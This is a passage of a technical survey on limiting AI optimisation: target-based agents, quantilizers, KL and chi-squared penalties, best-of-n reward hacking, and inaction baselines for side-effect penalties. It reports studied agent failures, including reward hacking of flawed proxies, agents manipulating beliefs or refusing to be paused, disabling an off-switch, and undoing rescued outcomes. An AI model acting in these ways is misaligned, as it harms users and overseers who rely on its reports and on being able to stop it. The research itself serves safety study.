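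In the full-disk example, variance ranks both mixes that include the archive last, without using any information about harm. This works only because the harmful option also has an extreme score. Deleting a colleague's folder would have zero variance if it freed exactly 20 GB.

The expected departure d does worse because averaging makes a rare disaster look like a modest change. It ranks wiping the archive one night in twenty ahead of deleting the logs two nights in three.

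Closeness to a default policy can also be misleading. Dima and colleagues measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one set of probabilities moves away from another. The careful operators free 15.9 GB on average. Among policies that average 20 GB, the closest to theirs wipes the archive about 2% of the time, twice as often as the operators do. Its true worth is about 0.7, compared with 1.55 for copying the operators. Doubling a very small probability barely changes the divergence, but here it provides most of the extra 4.1 GB.

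The project found similar problems when it tested the simplest criteria. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. When it minimises the extremity of its target, it harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rests. When it minimises the extremity of each step, it idles for four days and then harvests two, six and six. Both criteria were meant to prevent extreme actions, but they failed because they consider only one step ahead. Disordering potential and the variance of the total take later steps into account, but require more computation.

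Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any safety criterion, since a flawed criterion would become another proxy for the agent to over-optimise. Instead, the agent computes a penalty g(a), a weighted sum of the criteria, and picks each candidate action a with probability proportional to exp(−β × g(a)). As β increases from zero, the choice shifts from nearly uniform across the candidates to almost always the action with the lowest penalty.

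People within the project disagree about how much the randomness itself contributes. Dima and colleagues write that choosing at random among adequate actions can be a safety measure in its own right, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. In an exchange with readers of the posts, the project's side was more doubtful, arguing that unsafe ways of meeting a goal might not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them, so actions should be selected by explicit criteria. The disk example supports this doubt, since two of the six pairs include wiping the archive.

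One reader objected that the main danger is conflict between goals rather than maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still fight anyone who tries to stop it. The project's answer was that such an agent should refuse tasks that clash with other people's goals, and that targets may be necessary for safety but not sufficient. This answer concedes much of the objection, because the algorithm has no way to recognise such tasks.

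### Learning to hit a target

All of this assumes a known model. Before the planning work, an intern supervised by Heitzig tried to train target agents by trial and error. The intern started with Q-learning, in which an agent learns an estimate Q of the total that each action will bring, and a version of it that stores the estimates in a neural network.

In the first design, the agent aimed at every step for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest Q to the highest. In repeated bandit problems, the average result rose linearly with λ, as theory predicts. The relation looked quadratic in a simulated boat race, and both quadratic and noisy in an empty grid the agent had to cross. Nobody could therefore choose λ in advance to produce a given result.

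The intern next gave the agent a target total and tried two ways of updating it. The simpler way subtracts each reward from the target. This can fail: if the target is 10 and the agent happens to get a reward of 15, the new target is −5, which the agent may be unable to reach. The other way, rescaling, is used in the planning algorithm and avoids this problem in theory, but the agent learned less reliably with it. A maximiser only has to identify the action with the highest Q-value, whereas rescaling needs the Q-values themselves to be accurate. Early in training the Q-values were too low, so the agent overshot the target.

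Learning the upper and lower estimates separately helped somewhat. After 100,000 training steps both estimates were still too low, but after a million, rescaling matched subtraction in the bandit problem and the boat race. Rescaling still did poorly in the empty grid, perhaps because the two estimates came from visits to different parts of it, but the intern had not tested this explanation. These were small first experiments, and the difficulties led Heitzig to turn to planning. Dima and colleagues later mentioned preliminary results with a single measure that suggest learning is viable, but they gave no figures.

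Later work has moved away from exact targets. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes RS², a deep-learning method that prioritises reaching an aspiration level over maximising and adjusts how widely the agent explores according to how close it is to that level. Its suggested uses, such as keeping power supply or stock above a required amount, need a threshold rather than an exact target.

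*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses no target value. The agent softly maximises a measure of people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals, so it favours better actions without always taking the best. After a learning experiment in a grid world, the paper concludes that this might be safer than maximising an ordinary reward, but it lists possible side effects, including manipulation of people's beliefs and occasional refusal to be paused. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reports both tendencies.

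## Quantilizers: choosing from the better part of ordinary behaviour

A threshold or a target value leaves the agent with several acceptable options and no safe way to pick one. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer favours options that a trusted source would choose often. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The score pushes the agent towards useful actions, and human habits keep it away from bizarre ones.

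### The rule and its guarantee

A quantilizer needs a score U(a) for every action a, a base distribution P(a), and a fraction q between 0 and 1.

1. It ranks the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q, and discards the rest.
3. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, taking action a with probability P(a)/q.

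If the cut falls partway through an action, that action keeps only the part of its probability that fits within the cut. When several actions tie at the cut, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 the agent imitates the source. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions the source might take.

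Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the score ignores, and suppose c(a) is never negative. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes a. Discarded actions have Q(a) = 0 and the others have at most P(a)/q, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted source's. With q = 0.1 the factor is 10, and with q = 0.01 it is 100. Nobody has to know what the harms are, because the proof assumes only that c is never negative.

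The quantilizer also has the highest expected score of any rule that guarantees expected harm of at most k/q, if the designer knows only that the source's expected harm is at most k. In the worst case for a rule S, all the harm comes from the action a whose probability S has raised most relative to the source, from P(a) to S(a). That action's harm can be as large as k/P(a), so S's expected harm can reach k × S(a)/P(a). To guarantee no more than k/q, S must keep S(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. The highest expected score within those caps comes from giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

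The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* points out that an agent that maximises a mixture of score and ordinariness still tends to settle on one action, and all the hidden harm may lie in that action. The post also shows that the case for quantilization depends heavily on the assumption that hidden effects are only ever bad. If they could be unboundedly good or bad, only exact imitation would offer any guarantee. If hidden losses had a limit but hidden benefits did not, maximising could be the better choice.

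### Quantilizing the full disk

In the full-disk example, the base distribution comes from the careful operators. Of these operators, 20% compress the logs (B), 9% delete them (C), 1% wipe the archive (D), and the rest free too little space.

| q | What the agent does | Expected GB freed | Expected harm | Expected true worth |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Copies the operators | 15.9 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
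| 0.3 | B 0.667, C 0.3, D 0.033 | 37 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | C 0.9, D 0.1 | 67 | 14.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.01 | D always | 400 | 100 | −90 |

At q = 0.3 the expected harm equals the bound, 1.45 / 0.3, because deletion and wiping do all the harm and the agent can still choose both. At q = 0.01 the bound is 145 but the expected harm is 100, because the agent no longer deletes logs.

As q falls from 1 to 0.3, the agent discards only actions that leave the backup to fail, so true worth rises and equals 1.55/q. Below 0.3, the agent starts to discard log compression, the best option, and true worth becomes 10 − 1.45/q. This is negative when q is below 0.145, so an agent limited to the top seventh of ordinary behaviour (q ≈ 0.143) would do worse than one that was switched off.

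The best setting of q, 0.3, is also the share of operators who free at least 20 GB. At that setting the quantilizer is a satisficer that picks among the acceptable options in the same proportions as the operators. A satisficer with the same threshold that chose uniformly was worth −25, so the improvement comes entirely from following the operators' habits. This suggests that q can be set without measuring harm, by making it equal to the share of the trusted source's attempts that complete the task.

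Always compressing the logs would still be worth nearly twice as much. In the worst case it could multiply the operators' harm by 1/0.2 = 5. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 has the same worst-case factor and frees more space, but its true worth is only 2.75. The quantilizer is the best rule for a designer who knows nothing about which actions are harmful, but a designer who knows that the archive matters can do better.

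A reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, another LessWrong post, suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth. Another reader replied that the lower band would usually contain bad actions too. On the disk, skipping the top 1% and using the rest of the top 30% raises the worth to 8.45. This works because most of the harm is at the very top, but a designer who was unaware of the harm could not know that.

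A quantilizer does better when a good ordinary option scores nearly as high as the bad one. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximiser picks the third and gets 0.4. The unmodified model averages 0.74, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would average 0.88.

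### Trouble with the base distribution

MIRI acknowledges that everything depends on how designers specify the base distribution. Designers could ask many people to do the task and train a model to generate similar attempts. A reader of the introductory post pointed out that language models have also learned from a great deal of fiction, which skews their predictions of what people do. A near-perfect predictor of one person would cause a different problem, because it would put almost all its probability on a single action and leave the quantilizer nothing to select from. Predicting a varied group avoids that, but a wider group includes more careless people.

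Sometimes a limit on the number of bad options can replace the trusted source, though the limit itself still has to be justified. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states, and has them choose at random among states with high observed reward. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, and at most five of them are corrupt and really worth 0. The agent then averages at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, whereas a maximiser could settle permanently in a corrupt state.

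One reader asked whether a clever agent could stuff the list with trivial variations of a dangerous action. The reply was that the options are sampled from what people do, so a hundred ways of typing the wipe command would share the same 1% of probability.

Harm that is common in the trusted source is harder to deal with. For q between 0.3 and 1, the disk quantilizer multiplies the operators' average worth by 1/q, whether that average is positive or negative. If wiping the archive did 400 points of harm instead of 100, the operators would average −1.45 and the quantilizer with q = 0.3 would average −4.83, so doing nothing would be better than either. *When to use quantilization* argues in partial defence that people may forget to include some failures in a score, but ought not to omit mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for mistakes people notice, but less so for habits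 that harm someone else.

Other harms appear only when many agents act alike. Imagine a thousand servers that share a storage system, which fails if more than 500 compress their logs at once. If people ran the servers, about 200 would compress on a given night. With quantilizers at q = 0.3, about 667 would, and the storage would fail. The guarantee that a server's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level assumes that the other servers' behaviour stays fixed. For all thousand together, the bound is (1/0.3)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too weak to be useful. The bound also compounds when a single agent quantilizes many choices in succession. A designer could restore the factor of 1/q by quantilizing one plan for the whole fleet, but would need to know how people run whole fleets and would get less improvement on each server.

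Quantilizers are also poor at tasks that the trusted source would almost never accomplish. If one human attempt in a million succeeds, reliable success requires q of about one in a million, which raises the harm bound to a million times the human level. Arbital raises the same worry about the long run, where a quantilizer would fall short of good outcomes that are very improbable given the status quo. If the backup needed 35 GB, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 would fail on 29 nights out of 30 and wipe the archive on the remaining night, for an average worth of −4.5. The plain threshold would wipe it every time. Failing is usually better than wiping the archive, but it limits the method to tasks where doing moderately better than people is enough. According to *when to use quantilization*, finding out whether any important task fits will take experiments.

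### Penalties for leaving the reference model

Developers of language models already use a softer version of the same idea. They train a model to score well with a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖P) = Σ π(a) × log [π(a)/P(a)],

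where π is the trained policy and P the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer's divergence from its base is at most log(1/q), or 1.2 nats at q = 0.3.

A KL limit caps the average logarithm of the ratio π(a)/P(a), while a quantilizer caps the ratio itself for every action. A KL-limited agent can therefore put all of its permitted divergence into one high-scoring action. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence, Σ π(a)²/P(a) − 1, lies between the two because it penalises large ratios far more heavily than KL does. The table compares the three on the full disk example. Each agent maximises gigabytes freed and, under its own measure, may diverge from the operators as much as the quantilizer with q = 0.3 does.

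| Limit | Chance of wiping the archive | Expected GB freed | Expected true worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ratio at most 3.33 for every action (quantilizer) | 0.03 | 37 | 5.2 |
| χ² at most 2.33 | 0.16 | 77 | −11 |
| KL at most 1.2 nats | 0.41 | 170 | −35 |

The differences are this large because the archive scores so far above everything else.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for using the χ² penalty and applying it to a policy's occupancy measure, the share of time the policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Penalties on single actions can miss gradual drift. In the paper's diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

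They call a proxy "correlated" if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let ΔR be a new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and ΔM its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations measured under the base policy. Provided the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, they prove that

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × [ΔM − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

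If the bracket is positive, the true reward has gone up. The theorem doesn't promise that any policy will make it positive.

The number of gigabytes freed would not meet their definition, because its correlation with true worth across the operators' choices is −0.82. The correlation is negative only because one operator in a hundred wipes the archive, and without that operator it would be 0.73. A designer who had watched only a few dozen operators could easily miss that one and think the proxy was sound.

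Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, training each version five times. Some of their results, as median true reward, are as follows (higher is better, and traffic and glucose are in thousands):

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
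| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Each chatbot answer is a single choice, so penalties on occupancy and on actions are the same thing there, and the gain is small. In glucose control, the usual KL penalty did no better than the base policy, while the χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. However, these figures overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because they use whichever strength gave the best true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't measure.

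The practical difficulty is choosing the strength of the penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy that may be mediocre, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward's flaws. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that objectives in the style of Laidlaw's often could not both avoid exploitation and find the best policy in its test settings. Its own method needs no safe reference policy. It forecasts the result of each training update and filters out updates with bad results.

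### When the reference is only an imitation

A KL penalty keeps the agent near the reference model, but that model is only a prediction of what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can therefore fail to keep the agent close to human behaviour. Training makes KL(people‖model) small, which penalises the model for ruling out things people do but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things they never do. An agent can then raise that probability while staying close to the model.

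Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people always act as they have so far, and another is that they do so until some event E, then pursue the agent's score whatever the consequences. Both fit the data equally well until E happens, so the imitator can give the first more weight only because its program is shorter. The KL divergence of near-optimal pursuit of the score after E from the imitator's predictions is therefore at most roughly the length of the extra code that describes the score, the event and the switch. If the event and the score are simple, this divergence is small, however careful the people were.

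More data barely helps. Simple unprecedented events become rarer as data accumulates, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real system is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral 8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, with the untrained Mixtral writing the student's lines. A sentiment classifier scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward for more positive ones. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, after which the student said nothing either. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%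 of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence. Staying silent added little, since continued silence is easy to predict. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token (a word or part of one) was lower. Developers should therefore monitor the total over a task rather than the average per token.

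The experiment covers six trained agents in one odd setting. The researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. The resulting behaviour was condescending rather than dangerous. The budgets were also looser than they sound. Ten nats correspond to a quantilizer with q of about 1/22,000, whose harm bound would be 22,000 times the base level. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 over whole conversations would have a budget of only 2.3 nats. It would still have the underlying problem, because its bound is a multiple of the imitation's harm, not of the harm done by the people imitated.

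As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about human behaviour gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1 when the hypotheses differ, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, any policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the people it imitates. An earlier theorem implies that requests for help become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, so the proposal has no experimental support.

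### How much selection is too much

Best-of-n sampling limits a language model without retraining it. The model generates n answers, and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. Commenters on the introductory post recommend it as a simple stand-in for a quantilizer, and it has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its original probability, and expected harm is at most n times that of a single sample. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence from the original model, which is only 5.2 nats for 512 samples.

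In the full-disk example, best-of-n is worth 1.55 at n = 1 and peaks at 2.39 at n = 3. It turns negative at n = 8 and falls to −55 at n = 100, because the chance that at least one sample is a wipe, 1 − 0.99ⁿ, grows with n.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point after which more selection lowers true reward. They distinguish four patterns as selection increases: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and immediate decline. Their theorem says these are the only possible patterns for best-of-n and similar methods when true reward is bounded and non-negative. That seems too broad, because the average true reward can change direction twice. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half by proxy score and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles,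 and 0 for the rest. Under best-of-n it averages 0.59 for one sample, 0.37 for three, 0.70 for thirty and 0.37 for a hundred. Best-of-n does produce a single peak when true quality rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases, as it does on the disk.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the threshold and sets the amount of selection accordingly. It can adjust n or, in a method called soft best-of-n, how strongly the scores influence a random choice among the n answers. Either way, it needs true scores for some answers as well as proxy scores. Getting true scores may be practical for mathematics problems with known solutions, but much less so for an agent whose harm appears weeks later.

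Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar answers instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, where the reward model is also less reliable, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward and pick the answer with the highest adjusted reward. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, drawing up to 512 answers per problem and measuring accuracy. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

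| Test | Reward model alone: peak → 512 samples | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The last column is the most informative. On the two less familiar tests, choosing the most ordinary-looking answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. On BBH-Hard, even a penalised version of the reward model lowered the score by 7.5 points. These results come from one small language model, but they agree with a point in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that reducing optimisation pressure does not repair an unreliable reward.

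Distance from the base distribution does not measure danger by itself. If a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, as in one of Wahi's examples, any amount of selection is safe. But a small shift can do great harm if the exploit lies close to ordinary behaviour.

### Ordinary behaviour is not inaction

Quantilizers and related penalties compare the agent with a trusted source that acts. They restrain unusual behaviour, which is different from behaviour with large effects. The operators' own choices have an expected departure of 2.1 from leaving the server alone. Quantilizing at q = 0.3 raises this to 5.7, whereas compressing the logs every time would give 2.

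The difference is clearest when no action is needed. Suppose the disk already has enough space, and 95% of operators leave it alone while 5% tidy up. If the score still counts gigabytes freed, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 tidies needlessly on one night in six, and one with q = 0.05 does so every night. A rule that measures departure from inaction would favour leaving the server alone, regardless of how many operators tidy.

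An operator on night duty may routinely restart a service that has crashed. An agent that imitates operators would treat the restart as normal, but one that compares its actions with inaction would count it as a large effect, since the service would otherwise have stayed down. The first agent needs evidence about what people do, while the second must decide which action counts as doing nothing and then forecast what would happen if it took that action.

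## What counts as doing nothing

In the disk-space example, "doing nothing" could mean that the agent keeps running without issuing a command, hands the decision to an operator, or never runs at all. It could also mean doing nothing from the start or only from now on, and an agent that has already acted can do only the second.

The definition determines what the agent pays for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

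r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. For the same task and the same d, the choice of s′ alone can determine whether an agent behaves well or badly.

### Six baselines

Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent takes the no-op ∅ once, and Nᵗ(s) the state after t no-ops in a row.

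| Baseline | What the agent's results are compared with at time t |
|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ |
| Initial inaction | Nᵗ(s₀) |
| Stepwise inaction | N(sₜ₋₁) |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Nᵏ⁺¹(sₜ₋₁), set against Nᵏ(sₜ), for k = 0, 1, 2, … |
| Never deployed | The distribution P(w given ¬X) over worlds w, where ¬X means that the agent never switched on |
| Always defer | The course of events if a human made every decision |

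An inaction rollout is a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing from some state onwards. Comparing a rollout from the state after the action with one from the state after a no-op allows the agent's penalty to include the action's delayed effects.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. It notes that each baseline fits a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting state is a sensible reference if people have already arranged things well, and initial inaction is sensible if processes under way at the start will make them suit people. Stepwise inaction is sensible if people keep readjusting to what the agent has done.

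The never-deployed baseline comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). To define "never switched on" precisely, they imagine that the AI starts only if a signal passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the world as it would probably be if the signal were blocked. The designers can make that chance as small as they like, since a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is.

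If the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the baseline world would soon contain the AI. Conditioning on a blocked signal also mixes evidence with consequences, because a world where the signal is blocked may differ in ways the AI did not cause, such as the state of the gas. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a counterfactual reading might work better, but they use conditional probability for simplicity.

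An absent agent is also different from an idle one. If the operators rely on the agent to look after the server and it does nothing, nobody frees any space, and the night is worth 0. If they had never installed it, one of them would have dealt with the disk, and their choices are worth 1.55 on average. Clearing the temporary files is worth 0, so it is as good as having an idle agent but worse than having no agent.

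*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) says that Vanessa Kosoy proposed the always-defer baseline in 2021. This baseline applies to agents that can hand any decision to a human, and it equals the expected result of handing over every decision. On the server, it would again be 1.55.

### Interfering with other people's changes

The starting-state baseline works badly when anyone else is active. In a small simulated restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built in 2018, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But the customer eating the sushi counts as a departure from the starting state, so the agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three deviation measures. The third measure had no effect because the agent could never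 return to the starting state and so always received the maximum penalty. With either inaction baseline, agents left the dish alone, since the customer eats it in the baseline too.

An agent on the server could interfere in the same way. If a colleague deletes one of her old projects, an agent that compares the disk with its starting state has a reason to restore the project.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for interference incentives. The test sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the side-effects term remains. If some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, the agent has an interference incentive. In a deterministic world, penalties with an inaction baseline pass the test because doing nothing keeps the deviation at zero, and no policy can do better.

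"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" proposes a method that rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent interfered by taking the sushi in every episode. With the baseline, it got no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway, and the interference disappeared. A neural-network approximation was less exact, averaging 0.64 interferences per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

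Chance makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere on the occasions when this would happen, and should not break the vase itself on the others. A baseline averaged over both cases would not distinguish them, so the agent has to compare its effects with what would have happened on this particular occasion. This comparison can be made in a simulator by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to make it outside one.

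### A vase on a conveyor belt

In another of the 2018 experiments, an agent has 20 steps and earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Suppose the agent takes the vase off at step 1, the vase would otherwise have broken at step 3, and the agent loses 2 points for each step at which the vase's state differs from the baseline.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the vase is broken from step 3 onwards. If the agent leaves the real vase safely beside the belt, it incurs a penalty of 2 at each of the 20 steps and ends with 50 − 40 = 10. If it puts the vase back straight away and the vase breaks at step 5, it incurs the penalty at only four steps and ends with 50 − 8 = 42. The agent therefore collects the reward and then destroys the vase it rescued. Undoing earlier effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

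The agents in the experiment did this under five of the eight versions of the penalty. Two versions prevented it because they did not penalize reversible changes such as lifting the vase, so the agent had nothing to offset. The remaining version gave mixed results. An agent with no penalty nearly always left the vase safe, so the penalty caused the breakages.

With stepwise inaction, the agent receives a penalty of 2 once, for lifting the vase. At the next step the baseline already contains a vase beside the belt, so leaving it there adds no penalty and the agent ends with 48. The starting-state baseline also works well here, because a broken vase is further from its original condition than one beside the belt. All eight versions kept the vase safe under both baselines.

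### An open front door

The same 2020 paper describes a case where people would want the agent to undo its own action. An agent has to go to the shop, so it opens the front door and steps outside. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is 10 points, and the agent loses 1 point for the extra step needed to close the door. We can ignore any small penalties for moving the door itself.

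| Baseline | Cost of leaving the door open | Cost of closing it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting state or initial inaction | 10 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 10 | 11 |

Under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, the agent closes the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home. Plain stepwise inaction does not count the delayed effect. Opening the door breaks nothing at that step, and by the time the vase falls, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that later step.

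Rollouts correct the penalty but not the agent's behaviour. The forecast with the door open contains a broken vase and the forecast with it closed does not, so the agent receives a penalty of 10 as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome. Closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty, and it takes one more step. A deviation measure that counts improvements as well as losses would even add a second penalty for saving the vase.

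*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) gives a worse case. An agent accelerates a car along a straight road, and unless it brakes, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. Under a stepwise penalty, the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates. From then on the collision is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for it and would probably be penalized for braking. In a comment, Stuart Armstrong described the stepwise penalty as time-inconsistent. It treats the same collision as a harm before the car moves off and as normal a moment later.

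Comparing single steps can also understate an action's effect when the agent could act slightly later instead. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. They measure its prospects by how long it could stay on, discounting each later step by a factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives a value of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is only 1. In a rollout, the waiting agent keeps waiting until it is shut down, and the penalty rises to about 250.

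All of this requires predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing. The 2018 experiments used a perfect model of the no-op. The 2020 agents learned from experience instead, and predicted no change in any state where they had not yet tried doing nothing. This worked about as well as the perfect model in those grid worlds. In the door example, though, such an agent would not predict the wind's effect until it had stood outside and let the vase fall.

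### When doing nothing means a crash

Doing nothing can itself cause harm. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a stepwise baseline would not penalize an agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the deviation measure counts every change, it also penalizes the agent for steering round the bend.

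The initial inaction baseline, in which the agent has done nothing since the start, is better only if the car was parked at the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider an agent that takes over from a human at speed. In that case, initial inaction also leads to a crash. The never-deployed baseline may be safer here, since without the agent the human would probably have kept driving.

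The table shows how an agent would tend to behave under each baseline, assuming the deviation measure registers the relevant effects. The last column describes the baseline itself.

| Baseline | Customer's sushi | Vase on the belt | Front door | Baseline on the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it away | Keeps it safe | Closes it | An intact car, but also the traffic as it was at the start |
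| Initial inaction | Leaves it alone | Puts it back to break | Closes it | Parked car or crash, depending on the start |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Keeps it safe | Leaves it open and pays nothing for the vase | A crash, once it is one step away |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Leaves it alone | Keeps it safe | Leaves it open after paying for the vase | A crash |
| Never deployed | Leaves it alone | Puts it back, if nobody else would have saved it | Closes it | Whatever another driver would have done |
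| Always defer (to a careful human) | Leaves it alone | Keeps it safe | Closes it | A human driving normally |

The always-defer baseline ranks highest because, in that baseline, a competent person has already solved each problem. To use it in a penalty, the agent would need to predict accurately what that person would do. Quantilizers have the same difficulty with their base distribution.

### Rewarding the finished task

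Offsetting is bad when it undoes the task itself, such as saving the vase from the belt, and good when it undoes something that was only a means to the task, such as opening the door to go shopping. No baseline built from no-ops alone can distinguish these cases, so in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended keeping the initial inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the results that matter. The designer should reward every state in which the task is complete, not just the moment of completion.

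If the agent in the belt example receives a reward of 5 for each step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward of 50, leaving the vase beside the belt brings 20 × (5 − 2) = 60, while putting it back brings 4 × (5 − 2) = 12. The agent therefore keeps the vase safe, and it still has a reason to close the front door.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make side effects worthwhile. Suppose the agent can reach the belt only by breaking a second vase, which adds a penalty of 2 per step. The rescue still earns 20 × (5 − 2 − 2) = 20, while doing nothing earns only 10, from the two steps before the first vase breaks, so the agent breaks one vase to save another. Any reward between about 2.3 and 4.4 per step would prevent both this and the offsetting, but to find that range a designer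 has to know the penalty for each effect, and the penalty was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

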